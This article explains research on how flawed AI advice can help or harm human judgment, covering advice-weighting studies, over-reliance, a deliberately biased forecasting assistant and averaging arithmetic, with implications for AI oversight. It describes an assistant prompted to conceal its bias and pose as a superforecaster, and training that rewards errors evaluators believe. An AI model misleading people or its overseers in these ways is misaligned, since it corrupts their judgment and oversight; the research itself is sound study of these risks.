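# Why flawed AI advice can still improve human judgment, and what that means for oversight

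## What it means for flawed advice to help

AI systems now advise people on medical images, legal questions, forecasts, and whether another AI's answer is accurate. Much of this advice is flawed, whether because it is noisy, slanted in one direction, or wrong on some questions. Researchers have found that flawed advice still improves people's judgment in some settings and worsens it in others. Whether it helps or hurts has become a practical question for AI safety because people increasingly use AI to help them check the work of other AI.

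Psychologists first studied the same problem with human advisers. Suppose a student guesses that the Suez Canal opened in 1905, then sees that another student guessed 1830. The canal opened in 1869, so the first guess is 36 years too late and the advice is slightly worse, at 39 years too early. Yet if the student moves about a quarter of the way towards the advice, to 1885, the error falls to 16 years.

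### The advice experiment

The question and the two guesses come from Yaniv's *Receiving Other People's Advice* (2004), where they illustrate the standard experiment on advice, in which a person answers a question alone, sees someone else's answer, and then answers again. In Yaniv's first study, 30 undergraduates estimated the dates of 15 historical events. They then answered the same questions again on a computer, which showed each student their own first estimate next to one picked at random from a pool of 50 estimates by earlier students. The students earned a bonus for each final answer that was more accurate than average, and nobody told them the correct dates during the study.

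The main measure is the weight on advice, which is how far a person moves towards the advice as a share of how far they could have moved:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

In the Suez example this is (1885 − 1905) / (1830 − 1905) = −20 / −75, or about 0.27. The weight is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it outright. The mean weight in Yaniv's study was also 0.27. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which pools 129 datasets and 17,296 people, reports a somewhat larger typical shift of 32% of the way when the description of the adviser suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality.

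These averages hide a lot of variation. In Yaniv's study, 58% of the answers had a weight of about 0.3 or less and 22% had a weight of about 0.7 or more. The ratio is also unreliable when the advice is close to the first estimate, because a trivial change of mind then produces a very large weight. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), an experiment with 69 participants, therefore dropped rounds in which the advice and the first estimate were less than five units apart, and clipped every ratio to the range from 0 to 1. On this measure, it found no significant difference in the weight people gave to two AI advisers and a human expert.

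The weight on advice measures how much it influences people, not how much it helps them. The students in Yaniv's first study did benefit, with their average error falling from 56.2 years to 44.8. In a later study with 76 people, Yaniv had a computer make up the advice by shifting each person's first estimate by 15 to 75 years, half the time towards the truth and half the time away from it. People gave this invented advice about as much weight as the students had given real advice, but their average error did not change significantly, going from 65.6 years to 63.4. They had little to gain from the advice because it contained nobody else's knowledge.

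### Kinds of flaw

Yaniv treats an estimate as the sum of the truth, a constant bias and random error. Random error, or noise, makes some estimates too high and others too low, so averaging several sources reduces it. Averaging doesn't reduce a constant bias, because the bias pushes every estimate in the same direction.

A biased adviser can help a person whose own bias runs in the opposite direction. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged the probability that a white blood cell in a picture was cancerous. They practised with an AI classifier that was right about 94% of the time and then took a test without it. During practice, one group saw the classifier's original probabilities, which were much too cautious given its accuracy. A second group saw probabilities that the researchers had adjusted to match its accuracy, and a third saw only its verdicts.

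Novices at this task are far too confident. Only the people who had seen the overcautious probabilities became better calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities came closer to how often they were right. Their average calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041, where 0 is perfect. All the groups became slightly better at telling the cells apart, by similar amounts, so the flaw in the display seems to have reduced overconfidence without adding to what people learned about the cells. The next section covers research on a deliberately biased assistant for forecasting questions.

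On questions with a right and a wrong answer, an adviser can be right about some and wrong about others. It can also give a correct verdict but support it with bad reasons. For example, an AI might correctly call a claim false but cite a source that does not exist, which misinforms the reader about why the claim is false. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) describe an assistant at Google DeepMind that searches the web, quotes evidence, reasons about it and judges whether a sentence is accurate. They point out that its search results and quotations may still be sound and useful when its verdict is wrong.

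None of this requires the errors to be convincing, but training can make them so. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a proposed set-up in which a model picks an answer, writes a justification for it, and is rewarded according to how likely a human evaluator thinks the answer is to be correct. The model gets little reward for a mistake the evaluator notices, but as much for a mistake the evaluator believes as for a correct answer. After enough of this training, the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones people believe. An assistant whose errors are persuasive, whether by design or by training, is a misleading assistant, and it poses a harder problem than one that merely errs at the same rate.

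### Helping on average, and helping where the advice is wrong

The claim that flawed advice helps can mean two things. The weak claim is that people do better on average with the advice, although it is sometimes wrong. The strong claim is that people do better even on the items where it is wrong.

The Suez example fits the strong claim, but only for one question. It works because dates lie on a line and the truth happened to fall between the two guesses. A yes-or-no question has no middle ground, so a wrong verdict can help only in some other way, such as through evidence that comes with it or a second look that it prompts.

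Some simple accounting connects the two claims. Let *p* be the share of items on which the AI is right. Let *G* be the number of percentage points that people gain on those items, compared with people who have no assistant, and let *L* be the number of points they lose on the items where the AI is wrong. Then:

net gain = *p* × *G* − (1 − *p*) × *L*

Suppose people gain 20 points (*G*) on items the AI gets right and lose 30 (*L*) on items it gets wrong. If the AI is right three-quarters of the time, the net gain is 0.75 × 20 − 0.25 × 30, or 7.5 points. If it is right half the time, the result is 10 − 15, a net loss of 5 points. The advice breaks even when the AI's accuracy, *p*, equals *L* / (*G* + *L*), here 30/50 or 0.6, and the weak claim holds for any AI more accurate than that. Under the strong claim, people also improve on the items the AI gets wrong, so *L* is negative. The advice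 then helps on net however often the AI errs, provided that it does no harm where the AI is right.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected data that closely fit this formula. Their raters answered 3,957 questions that arise in checking AI systems, such as whether an AI agent's plan is unsafe or whether a model is being deceptive. The human answer was the most common one among three raters. In one condition, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, in random order, each with a short rationale. In another, they worked through subtasks generated by Google's Gemini, many with an answer already filled in.

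| Case | AI right on | Gain where AI is right | Loss where AI is wrong | Break-even accuracy | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 75% | 20 | 30 | 60% | +7.5 |
| Same, with a weaker AI | 50% | 20 | 30 | 60% | −5 |
| Shi and colleagues, candidate answers | 65.3% | 7.3 | 16.1 | 69% | −0.8 |
| Shi and colleagues, subtasks | 63.4% | 11.5 | 14.4 | 56% | +2.0 |

With the candidate answers, people did better on the questions Sonnet got right, but their accuracy on those it got wrong dropped from 36.7% to 20.6%. The two effects nearly canceled, and overall accuracy fell from 62.5% to 61.7%. Sonnet would have had to be right about 69% of the time for the candidate answers to leave overall accuracy unchanged. The subtasks raised accuracy slightly, so they meet the weak claim, but neither method comes close to meeting the strong one.

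Shi and colleagues present these figures as comparisons between conditions and do not claim that the assistance caused the differences. They also sorted the questions by whether the model answered correctly on its own, and that answer may differ from the advice a given rater saw. Since each method came with a different model, it is unclear whether the method or the model made the subtasks work better. The formula is only an accounting identity. *G* and *L* depend on the people, the task and how the advice appears on the screen, and they can change when *p* does. People who learn that an assistant is nearly always right may well stop checking it, which would raise *L* just as errors become rare.

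### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Researchers call the loss term over-reliance, which means that the AI makes people do worse than they would have done alone on the items it gets wrong. Errors that people would have made anyway don't count. In the data from Shi and colleagues, unaided raters already missed 63% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong. Raters who saw Sonnet's candidate answers missed 79%, so only the 16-point difference could be over-reliance.

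Under-reliance, the opposite of over-reliance, occurs when people stay wrong on items where the AI is right. Jain and colleagues measured both on 280 sentences for which their fact-checking assistant had low confidence. Where the assistant's verdict was right, unaided raters were correct 71.3% of the time. Raters who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict reached 86%, so some under-reliance remained. This display reduced under-reliance more than the other types of help did, but it also caused the most over-reliance, making raters significantly less accurate where the verdict was wrong.

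One display avoided this trade-off. Raters who saw only the search results and quoted evidence, with no reasoning or verdict, were correct 79.3% of the time when the assistant was right. When it was wrong, they were correct 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% for unaided raters, a difference small enough to be chance. This is good evidence that the help did no detectable harm on the items the assistant got wrong, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that the help improved judgment on them.

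### Two baselines

All of these comparisons use the unaided baseline, which is how well the same kind of person does on the same items without an assistant. Another comparison uses the deference baseline, which is the accuracy, *p*, that a person would get by accepting the AI's answer every time.

Advice from a model can make people more accurate than they were alone but still less accurate than the model. Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, on medicine, two areas of law, and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The researchers chose the questions so that the language model, when asked directly, was right on three of the four. Participants answered alone, talked with the model, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%. Copying the model's direct answers would have given them 75%.

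To do better than deferring to the AI, a person has to correct more errors than they introduce. Suppose the AI gets 75 of 100 two-choice questions right. Someone who wrongly rejects one in five of the right answers loses 15, and must correct 15 of the 25 wrong answers just to match the AI's score, which is hard but possible. Improving on the AI's answers gets harder as the AI gets better. If it gets 95 right, someone who wrongly rejects only one in twenty of the right answers loses almost five, and must correct nearly all of the five wrong answers to make up for it.

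Researchers call it complementarity when a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. Yaniv's students achieved the equivalent with human advisers. Their final error was 44.8 years, lower than both their own first error of 56.2 and the advisers' 49.6. This is less common with AI. Recchia and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which human-AI combinations did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone.

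### Why AI oversight depends on this

Someone who only needs answers should probably defer to the AI if they can't do better by using their own judgment. An overseer, the person or weaker model that judges whether an AI's output is acceptable, can't simply defer, because accepting every answer from a model that is right 75% of the time gives a score of 75% but catches none of the model's errors.

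AI developers rely on such judgments both to train models and to evaluate finished ones. People rate or compare a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards the kind they rated highly. Jain and colleagues note that even where AI raters have taken over some of the rating, developers still use human judgments to train and test those raters. Outputs keep getting longer and more complex, and a rater who misses an error may reward it.

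Scalable oversight is the study of how to supervise AI on tasks the overseer could not judge well alone, usually by giving the overseer help from AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites a 2016 definition that emphasizes using limited human attention well and a 2022 definition that emphasizes systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. Researchers at Google DeepMind prefer the term "amplified oversight" because "scalable" can also mean handling many outputs.

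The same paper reports no documented case of a leading AI developer using these protocols in production, but less formal versions are already in use. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, used what it called "often-unreliable AI agents" for much of its analysis of more than a thousand very long records of AI agents at work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists AI-assisted oversight as one way to supervise agents that take too many actions for people to approve each one.

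For an overseer, the items where the assistant is wrong also matter more than their number suggests. The net-gain formula weights every item equally, but approving a dangerous plan usually does more harm than rejecting a harmless one. Raters in a study by Shi and colleagues judged detailed unsafe plans by AI agents correctly 89.7% of the time without help, 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with subtasks. Their accuracy on the safe plans went up. Assistance of this kind could raise an overseer's average score while letting more unsafe plans through.

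## A deliberately biased forecasting assistant

The most direct test of whether bad advice can help comes from forecasting. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) gave one group an AI assistant instructed to forecast badly. On average, this group made smaller errors than a control group whose assistant gave no forecasts, and about the same errors as a group with a good assistant. The strength of this evidence depends on one question about bitcoin and on how the study scored wild guesses.

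### How the experiment worked

The researchers recruited 1,152 people through Prolific, a website that pays research participants, and kept the 991 who passed an attention check and used their assistant. On November 21, 2023, the participants forecast six numbers, including the bitcoin network's computing speed on December 31, the number of migrants who would reach Europe across the Mediterranean in December, and the exchange rate between the dollar and the ruble. Participants earned $5, and the ten most accurate had a chance at one of three $100 prizes.

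Everyone got a link to a chat assistant that looked like ChatGPT and had to use it at least once. Chance decided which of three assistants they got:

- The good assistant was OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo with a prompt that drew on research by Philip Tetlock, one of the study's authors, into "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The prompt told the model to start from what had happened in similar past cases, adjust for current circumstances, weigh the evidence on both sides and state its uncertainty.
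- The biased assistant was the same model with a prompt to ignore past cases, take an extreme position, admit no uncertainty and give only the evidence for its own view. The prompt also told it to hide its bias and to convince people that it was a superforecaster.
- The control group's assistant was DaVinci-003, a much weaker OpenAI model, with an instruction to be helpful but never to forecast.

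To check the prompts, the researchers asked both versions of GPT-4-Turbo the six questions directly. The good assistant's forecasts were off by 4% to 55%, and the biased assistant's by 13% to 471%. The biased assistant was further off on every question. The researchers call it "noisy", but it was biased in Yaniv's terms because its forecasts were always too high.

The error on each question was the distance between a person's forecast and the true number. Participants could enter any number, so the researchers capped the most extreme errors because a few enormous guesses could have distorted the averages. They then divided each error by the standard deviation of the control group's errors on that question, which let them average across questions about flights and exchange rates, and capped the results again at three standard deviations. They had preregistered the first cap for the control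 group only, but extended it to all the groups because outliers had made the groups differ by up to three orders of magnitude on some questions.

### The results, with and without bitcoin

The table shows how far off each assistant was when the researchers asked it directly, followed by the mean error of the people in each group.

| Question | Good assistant's own forecast | Biased assistant's own forecast | Error, control group | Error with good assistant | Error with biased assistant |
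|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones Transportation Average | −6% | +13% | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Migrants crossing the Mediterranean | +20% | +471% | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Bitcoin network's computing speed | −49% | +57% | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
| Commercial flights in operation | −4% | +46% | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| AI papers posted in December | −55% | +322% | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Rubles per dollar | −15% | +70% | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
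| Mean of all six | | | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Mean without bitcoin | | | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

Across all six questions, mean error was 24% lower among the good assistant's users than in the control group, and 28% lower among the biased assistant's users. Both reductions are far larger than chance would produce, but the difference between them could be due to chance. In the first version of the paper, from February 2024, Schoenegger and colleagues concluded that the main effect "is not the model's prediction capabilities, but rather something else". In their later version, they say only that the model's predictions are not the sole cause.

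The bitcoin question asked for the network's hash rate, measured as how many trillion calculations its computers perform each second. The right answer was in the hundreds of millions. Many people seem to have confused the hash rate with the price of a bitcoin, which was then in the tens of thousands of dollars. People with the biased assistant were at most half as likely as the others to give a number that could have been the price, and their median forecast was about 100,000 times as high. The assistant's exaggeration happened to counteract a mistake that made people's answers far too low.

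It is less clear why the good assistant didn't help on this question. The published medians imply a median error of about 2.6 in both the control group and the good assistant's group, and about 1.1 in the biased assistant's group. A guess that is thousands of times too small misses by nearly the whole true value, so an error of 2.6 probably corresponds to that value. If so, the good assistant's own forecast, which was 49% too low, would have had an error of about 1.3. At least half of its users therefore gave answers much worse than the one the researchers got by asking it directly. They may not have asked for a number, may have received a different one, or may not have believed it. The researchers say they are unsure what happened.

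Without the bitcoin question, mean error is 41% below the control group's for the good assistant's users and 29% below for the biased assistant's users, and all three groups differ significantly from one another. The researchers chose this exclusion after seeing the data, so it is exploratory. Dropping the question on which the biased assistant had its largest advantage was also bound to make it look worse. Still, the exclusion is reasonable because many participants apparently answered a different question. If the common mistake had made answers too high, the biased assistant's exaggeration would have increased the error.

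Schoenegger and colleagues also used the medians as a simple group forecast. Across all six questions, the average error of these medians was 0.55 for the control group, 0.52 with the good assistant and 0.41 with the biased one. Without the bitcoin question, the figures were 0.15, 0.11 and 0.28, so the group forecasts made with the biased assistant were clearly worse than the control group's.

On the same five questions, the biased assistant lowered the mean error from 0.67 to 0.47 but raised the error of the medians from 0.15 to 0.28. Wild guesses affect means much more than medians, so both results make sense if the assistant stopped some people from making such guesses but made more typical forecasters less accurate.

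### Why the biased assistant might have helped

Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that talking to a capable model that offers numerical forecasts and quantifies its uncertainty may lead people to think harder. This can't fully explain the biased assistant's effect, because its prompt told it not to acknowledge uncertainty. The control group also had to use a chat assistant, so chatting alone doesn't explain the difference, although a weak model that won't forecast may give people less to think about. The paper reports no measure of how long or how carefully anyone thought.

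The biased assistant's users gained most over the control group on bitcoin (0.52), the Dow Jones average (0.48) and flights (0.36), the three questions where its forecasts were least wrong, at 13% to 57% too high. On the other three, where its forecasts were 70% to 471% too high, its users gained 0.21 on AI papers and 0.03 on migrants, and did 0.11 worse on the ruble. If the gains came mainly from extra thought, their size shouldn't depend much on how wrong the advice was. Six questions are too few to establish a pattern, but these results suggest that the content of the advice mattered.

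Another possibility is that people guessed too low and the assistant too high, so their errors canceled. This almost certainly happened to some extent on the bitcoin question. Suppose someone starts close to zero and moves 27% of the way towards the advice, the average weight in Yaniv's study. A forecast that is 57% too high would bring them to 42% of the true value, while the good assistant's forecast would bring them only to 14%. For the other questions, the paper reports the size of people's errors but not their direction, so we can't tell how often they canceled. The participants also didn't record a forecast before consulting the assistant, so nobody can calculate how much weight they gave its advice.

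The best explanation is that even the bad forecasts gave the right order of magnitude. Few people know whether thousands or millions of commercial flights operate on a given day. A forecast that is 46% too high is still accurate enough to show which, even if it comes from a model instructed to be extreme. To follow the prompt and give a number "very different from any historical trend", the model needs some information about the trend, and its exaggerated number may still be much closer to the truth than a layperson's guess.

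The scoring rewards this kind of help. On the flights question, the control group's errors had a mean of 0.39 and a standard deviation of 1.00, which is roughly what would happen if one person in eight were about three units off and everyone else were almost exactly right. When a few wild guesses set the scale like this, being 46% off can add very little to a person's measured error. This would explain why the biased assistant's users had a mean error of 0.03 on flights, compared with 0.15 for people whose assistant was only 4% off. The researchers note that most of the biased group's advantage over the other two came from having fewer forecasts at the cap.

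The biased assistant still helped people who started out with almost no idea of the answer, since someone who would have been wrong by a factor of a thousand is better off being wrong by half. But judging by the medians, people with a reasonable idea of the answer were better off without it.

### What the control group leaves open

Every forecast that the researchers got directly from the biased assistant was wrong, but its users still had lower mean errors than the control group on five of the six questions. The experiment had no group without an assistant for comparison, which limits how far this result supports the strong claim.

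The researchers gave the control group a weak model, DaVinci-003, because they worried that people without a chat assistant would rush through the questions, which would make the other groups look better than they should. They also considered DaVinci-003 roughly as capable as the free chatbots people could already use, and so unlikely to give the control group much of an advantage. They acknowledge that AI assistants could make people's forecasts worse than their unaided ones, though they think this unlikely. If the weak model misled or distracted the control group, the experiment overstates how much both versions of GPT-4-Turbo helped.

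The control group's assistant also differed from the others in two ways, because it was a weaker model and refused to forecast. A version of GPT-4-Turbo that discussed the questions without giving numbers would have helped separate the effect of the conversation from the effect of the forecasts.

The small number of questions also limits how far the result generalizes. With 991 participants, chance differences between people are unlikely to explain it, but removing one of the six questions changed which assistant came out ahead, and another six could easily give a different ranking. The biased assistant was also unusual. It was prompted to sound reasonable but also to choose extreme numbers, which a misleading assistant would probably avoid.

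### Later studies of people forecasting with AI

No one seems to have run a direct replication with a deliberately biased assistant. The closest later experiment does have a group without AI, but it is a small pilot. In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) put 78 people in teams of three, some with access to one of four language models and some without. They forecast events from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet real money. Ming scored each person's forecasts by squared error, on a scale where 0 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 25.

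People without AI scored 14.7 on average, while the four models alone averaged 5.5. Ming sorted the people who had AI by how they used it:

- The 24 who mostly adopted the model's answer scored 10.4.
- The nine who used the model to check a guess they had already made scored 31.7, which is worse than always answering 50%.
- The nine who reasoned back and forth with the model scored 3.8.

The average score with AI across all 42 people comes to about 13.6, only slightly better than without it. Ming identified the styles afterwards from how people had worked, and the people who reasoned with the model also scored higher on curiosity and intellectual humility. The differences between styles may therefore reflect people's traits rather than how they used the model.

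A separate group of 30 people in Ming's study used a model that asked questions to prompt their own reasoning instead of giving answers. Those who would otherwise have copied the model scored 14.9, about the same as people without AI. The questions apparently didn't help these people much without an answer, although this model was also the weakest kind in the study.

In *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) combined forecasts with a formula, without any human deliberation. They took 4,974 questions that had forecasts from markets, crowds of forecasters or statistical models, and added forecasts from four language models that had not seen the existing ones. After calibration, the best language model's squared error was 25% higher than that of the existing forecasts, yet adding the models' forecasts to the existing ones reduced the error by 3.35%. Less accurate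 forecasts can evidently contain information that better ones lack. When the models saw the existing forecast first, the value they could add fell by about half.

These models were meant to be accurate, though, and the formula weighted each one based on past results. Someone using a biased assistant for the first time has no such record. A similar pattern appears when people advise models. In *Wisdom of the silicon crowd*, GPT-4 and Claude 2 became 17% to 28% more accurate after seeing the median human forecast, but averaging the human and machine forecasts was more accurate still.

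Errors can also cancel across a group of people if their errors differ. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, and cited a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. People who consult different AI systems may therefore make similar mistakes. Spiro found no clear sign of this on the forecasting platform Metaculus after ChatGPT came out, but the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated.

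### How good AI forecasters are now

When the experiment took place, the best evidence on GPT-4 was a tournament in which it had done no better than always answering 50%. AI systems are now close to the best human forecasters. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems' accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters on its benchmark. The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, and the institute uses a statistical extrapolation to account for the time since then. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a stake in the answer, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness.

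Metaculus compares people and AI systems on the same current questions. In results from December 1, 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Four of the professionals still did better individually than every AI system. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

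Most people would probably now forecast better by copying one of these systems than by trying to improve on its answer. A repeat of the 2023 experiment would therefore need to compare participants' forecasts with the good assistant's own, as well as with those of people who had no AI.

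## Averaging and anchoring: how a wrong number can move a judgment the right way

People who get a number from an adviser usually move part of the way towards it rather than adopting it outright. This partial move can reduce their error even when the advice is much worse than their own guess. How far they can safely move depends on how wrong the two estimates are and on whether they tend to be wrong in the same direction.

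### The arithmetic of a partial move

Suppose someone gives the advice a weight of *w*, so that their final estimate is (1 − *w*) times their first estimate plus *w* times the advice. Their errors then combine in the same proportions:

final error = (1 − *w*) × own error + *w* × error of the advice

Squaring this and averaging over many questions gives the new mean squared error:

new error = (1 − *w*)²*H* + *w*²*A* + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*C*

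Here *H* is the mean squared error of the person's first estimates, *A* is that of the advice, and *C* is the mean product of the two errors. *C* is positive if the person and the adviser tend to miss in the same direction, negative if they tend to miss in opposite directions, and close to zero if there is no such tendency. The advice helps when the new error is smaller than *H*, which simplifies to:

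*wA* + 2(1 − *w*)*C* < (2 − *w*)*H*

If a person's first estimates typically miss by 20 units and an adviser's typically miss by 40, *H* is 400 and *A* is 1,600. The table shows the person's new mean squared error at different weights.

| Weight on advice | Unrelated errors (*C* = 0) | Shared errors (*C* = 200) | Opposed errors (*C* = −200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| 0.1 | 340 | 376 | 304 |
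| 0.2 | 320 | 384 | 256 |
| 0.3 | 340 | 424 | 256 |
| 0.4 | 400 | 496 | 304 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 600 | 400 |
| 1 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 |

If the errors are unrelated, giving the advice a weight of 0.3 reduces the person's error from 400 to 340, even though the adviser typically misses by twice as much as the person. A weight of 0.4 leaves the error unchanged, and simple averaging (a weight of 0.5) increases it. If *C* is 200, the shared errors remove the benefit, and a weight of 0.3 raises the error to 424.

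The best weight is (*H* − *C*) / (*H* + *A* − 2*C*), and the break-even weight is twice that. If *C* is as large as *H*, moving towards the advice doesn't help at any weight. In the example, if neither the person nor the adviser is biased, this happens when their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Spiro's average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three language models is well above that. At 0.77, adding a second model's estimate to the first can help only if the second model's typical error is less than 1.3 times the first's.

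### Bracketing

On a single question, the benefit of averaging depends mostly on whether the two estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth. Larrick and Soll call this bracketing in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*. In their experiments, many people wrongly thought that averaging two people's guesses is no more accurate than picking one guess at random.

*The Wisdom of Many in One Mind* (Herzog and Hertwig, 2009) gives an example in which the true value is 100. If two people guess 110 and 120, the average is 115, which is off by 15, the same as the average of their errors. If the second person guesses 80 instead, that guess is still off by 20, but the average is 95, which is off by only 5.

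Advice on the same side of the truth as the first estimate has to be more accurate than that estimate to be sure of helping. If the advice is on the opposite side and the two are weighted equally, it can be almost three times as wrong as the first estimate and still help. For any weight *w* on the advice, its error must be less than (2 − *w*) / *w* times that of the first estimate. At the mean weight of 0.27 in Yaniv's study, the advice could be more than six times as wrong and still help.

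Bracketing is less common than these examples suggest. Herzog and Hertwig asked 101 students to date 40 historical events, and estimates from two different students bracketed the true date only 17.6% of the time. Averaging them still reduced the error by about 7%. When students answered the same question twice, their two estimates bracketed the true date 7.9% of the time, and averaging them reduced the error by just 0.3%, because a second estimate based on the same knowledge mostly repeats the first one's error.

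### Why people underweight advice, and what it costs them

Psychologists have repeatedly found that people give advice less weight than it deserves, a tendency they call egocentric discounting. In Harvey and Fischer's *Taking Advice* (1997), people received a low, medium or high level of training on a judgment task, then got advice but no further feedback. They took more advice from advisers more experienced than themselves, but even experienced people took some from novices. Harvey and Fischer suggest that people are reluctant to reject help completely. According to Yaniv, participants in this experiment moved about 20% to 30% of the way towards the advice.

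*Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) measured the weight people gave to advice in three studies and their willingness to pay for it in a fourth. People discounted the advice relative to their own opinions. They also formed views of their advisers quickly, and advisers lost a good reputation more easily than they gained one. Yaniv argues that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own estimate but usually can't see the adviser's.

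If so, people with more reasons of their own should discount advice more, and in Yaniv's first study they did. The more knowledgeable half of the students gave the advice a mean weight of 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the rest. In a second study, with 48 people, the more knowledgeable half also gave less weight to advice further from their own estimate. Their mean weight fell from 0.33 for the nearest advice to 0.17 for the furthest. The others gave distant advice about as much weight as near advice.

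Discounting protects people from bad advice. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* reports that people typically give a weight of 32% to advice from advisers described as low quality. At that weight, an adviser whose errors are unrelated to the person's own makes the person's judgment worse only if the adviser's typical error is more than 2.3 times as large as the person's. With simple averaging, the limit is about 1.7 times.

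Discounting advice may also do little harm when the adviser is about as good as the person. Yaniv calculated that the best weight in the first study would have averaged 0.44, well above the actual 0.27. But raising every weight by the difference would have reduced the students' final errors by only another 3% to 6%, a reduction that could be due to chance. Errors in the table above also change little near the best weight. They are 340, 320 and 340 at weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3.

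These calculations assume that people blend the two numbers, but often they don't. Soll and Larrick (2009) compared two basic strategies, averaging the two estimates and choosing one of them, using a model with three inputs: how much the two judges differ in accuracy, how likely the person is to spot the better one, and how much the judges' information overlaps. To their surprise, averaging was more effective.

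People can give advice the same mean weight whether they combine it with their own estimates or choose between the two. In the example with unrelated errors, someone who always moves 30% of the way towards the advice ends up with an error of 340. Someone who adopts the advice outright on a random 30% of questions and ignores it on the rest has an error of 760, because each answer uses only one estimate and so their own errors and the adviser's cannot cancel. Yaniv's students did some of both. *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (Bednarik and Schultze, 2015) finds that even people who misjudge the right weights often do better by weighting than by averaging equally, and that weighting has a larger advantage over choosing.

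*Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026) measured how much accuracy people lose by using advice poorly. Participants watched a cloud of moving dots for half a second, marked the direction they thought the dots were drifting, and stated their confidence. They then saw an artificial adviser's answer and confidence, gave a final answer, and learned the true direction. An answer counted as accurate if it was within 10 degrees of the true direction. Each participant worked with seven advisers, most of them modelled on the participant's own performance but with one trait changed, such as accuracy or average confidence. The researchers compared participants with a statistical model that made the best use of everything the participant had seen so far.

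In the first of two experiments, with 46 people, accuracy rose from 42% to 51% on average. Participants gave advice a mean weight of 0.36, although the advisers were about as accurate as they were, which would justify a weight of about 0.5. Underweighting advice lost them the most accuracy when the adviser was good. An adviser about 20 percentage points more accurate than the participant raised accuracy by 16 points, but the model would have raised it by another 12. With a less accurate adviser, people did about as well as they had alone, and the model did only about one point better.

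Participants also gave more weight to advisers who sounded more confident on average, whether or not those advisers were more accurate. In the second experiment, people made the same mistakes even after seeing their own and each adviser's accuracy, average confidence and reliability of confidence.

### Anchoring

Averaging works because the adviser knows something, or at least makes different mistakes. A number can also influence people when it contains no information. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among participants who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45 among those who saw it stop at 65.

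This pull is called anchoring. The two anchors were 55 points apart and the medians were 20 points apart, so the estimates shifted by about 36% of the difference. That is close to the typical weight people give advice, although Tversky and Kahneman's participants, unlike those in advice studies, didn't make a first estimate. In later experiments on advice, people moved towards estimates that the researchers had told them were useless. So the weight someone gives advice doesn't by itself show whether they are using the adviser's knowledge or just being pulled towards a number.

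Accuracy can help separate the two. Yaniv invented advice by shifting people's own estimates, so it repeated each person's error and added a new one. This makes *C* about equal to *H* in the formula, so no fixed weight can help. But people gave somewhat more weight to advice that pointed towards the truth. Among the more knowledgeable half, the weights for near, intermediate and far advice were 0.33, 0.33 and 0.27 when it pointed the right way, and 0.29, 0.23 and 0.18 when it pointed the wrong way. This may explain why their errors fell slightly, if the fall wasn't just chance.

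An anchor with no information can still help by luck. Someone who would have guessed too high benefits if the wheel stops on a low number. An anchor can also reduce the average error of a whole group if the members' guesses are scattered widely enough. Suppose the true answer is 30, people's guesses are centred on it with a typical error of 20, and the wheel stops at 65. If everyone moves 36% of the way to 65, the mean squared error falls from 400 to about 323, because narrowing the scatter removes more squared error than shifting the average adds. For better-informed people, with a typical error of 10, the same pull doubles the mean squared error from 100 to about 200. The biased forecasting assistant may have worked partly in this way, since it reduced the mean error mostly by preventing extreme guesses.

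This is not a reason to rely on an anchor. The number is unrelated to the right answer, so people can't tell whether a particular spin will improve their estimate. To decide how much weight they could safely give the anchor, they would need to know how far it is from the right answer, and if they knew that, they wouldn't need the anchor.

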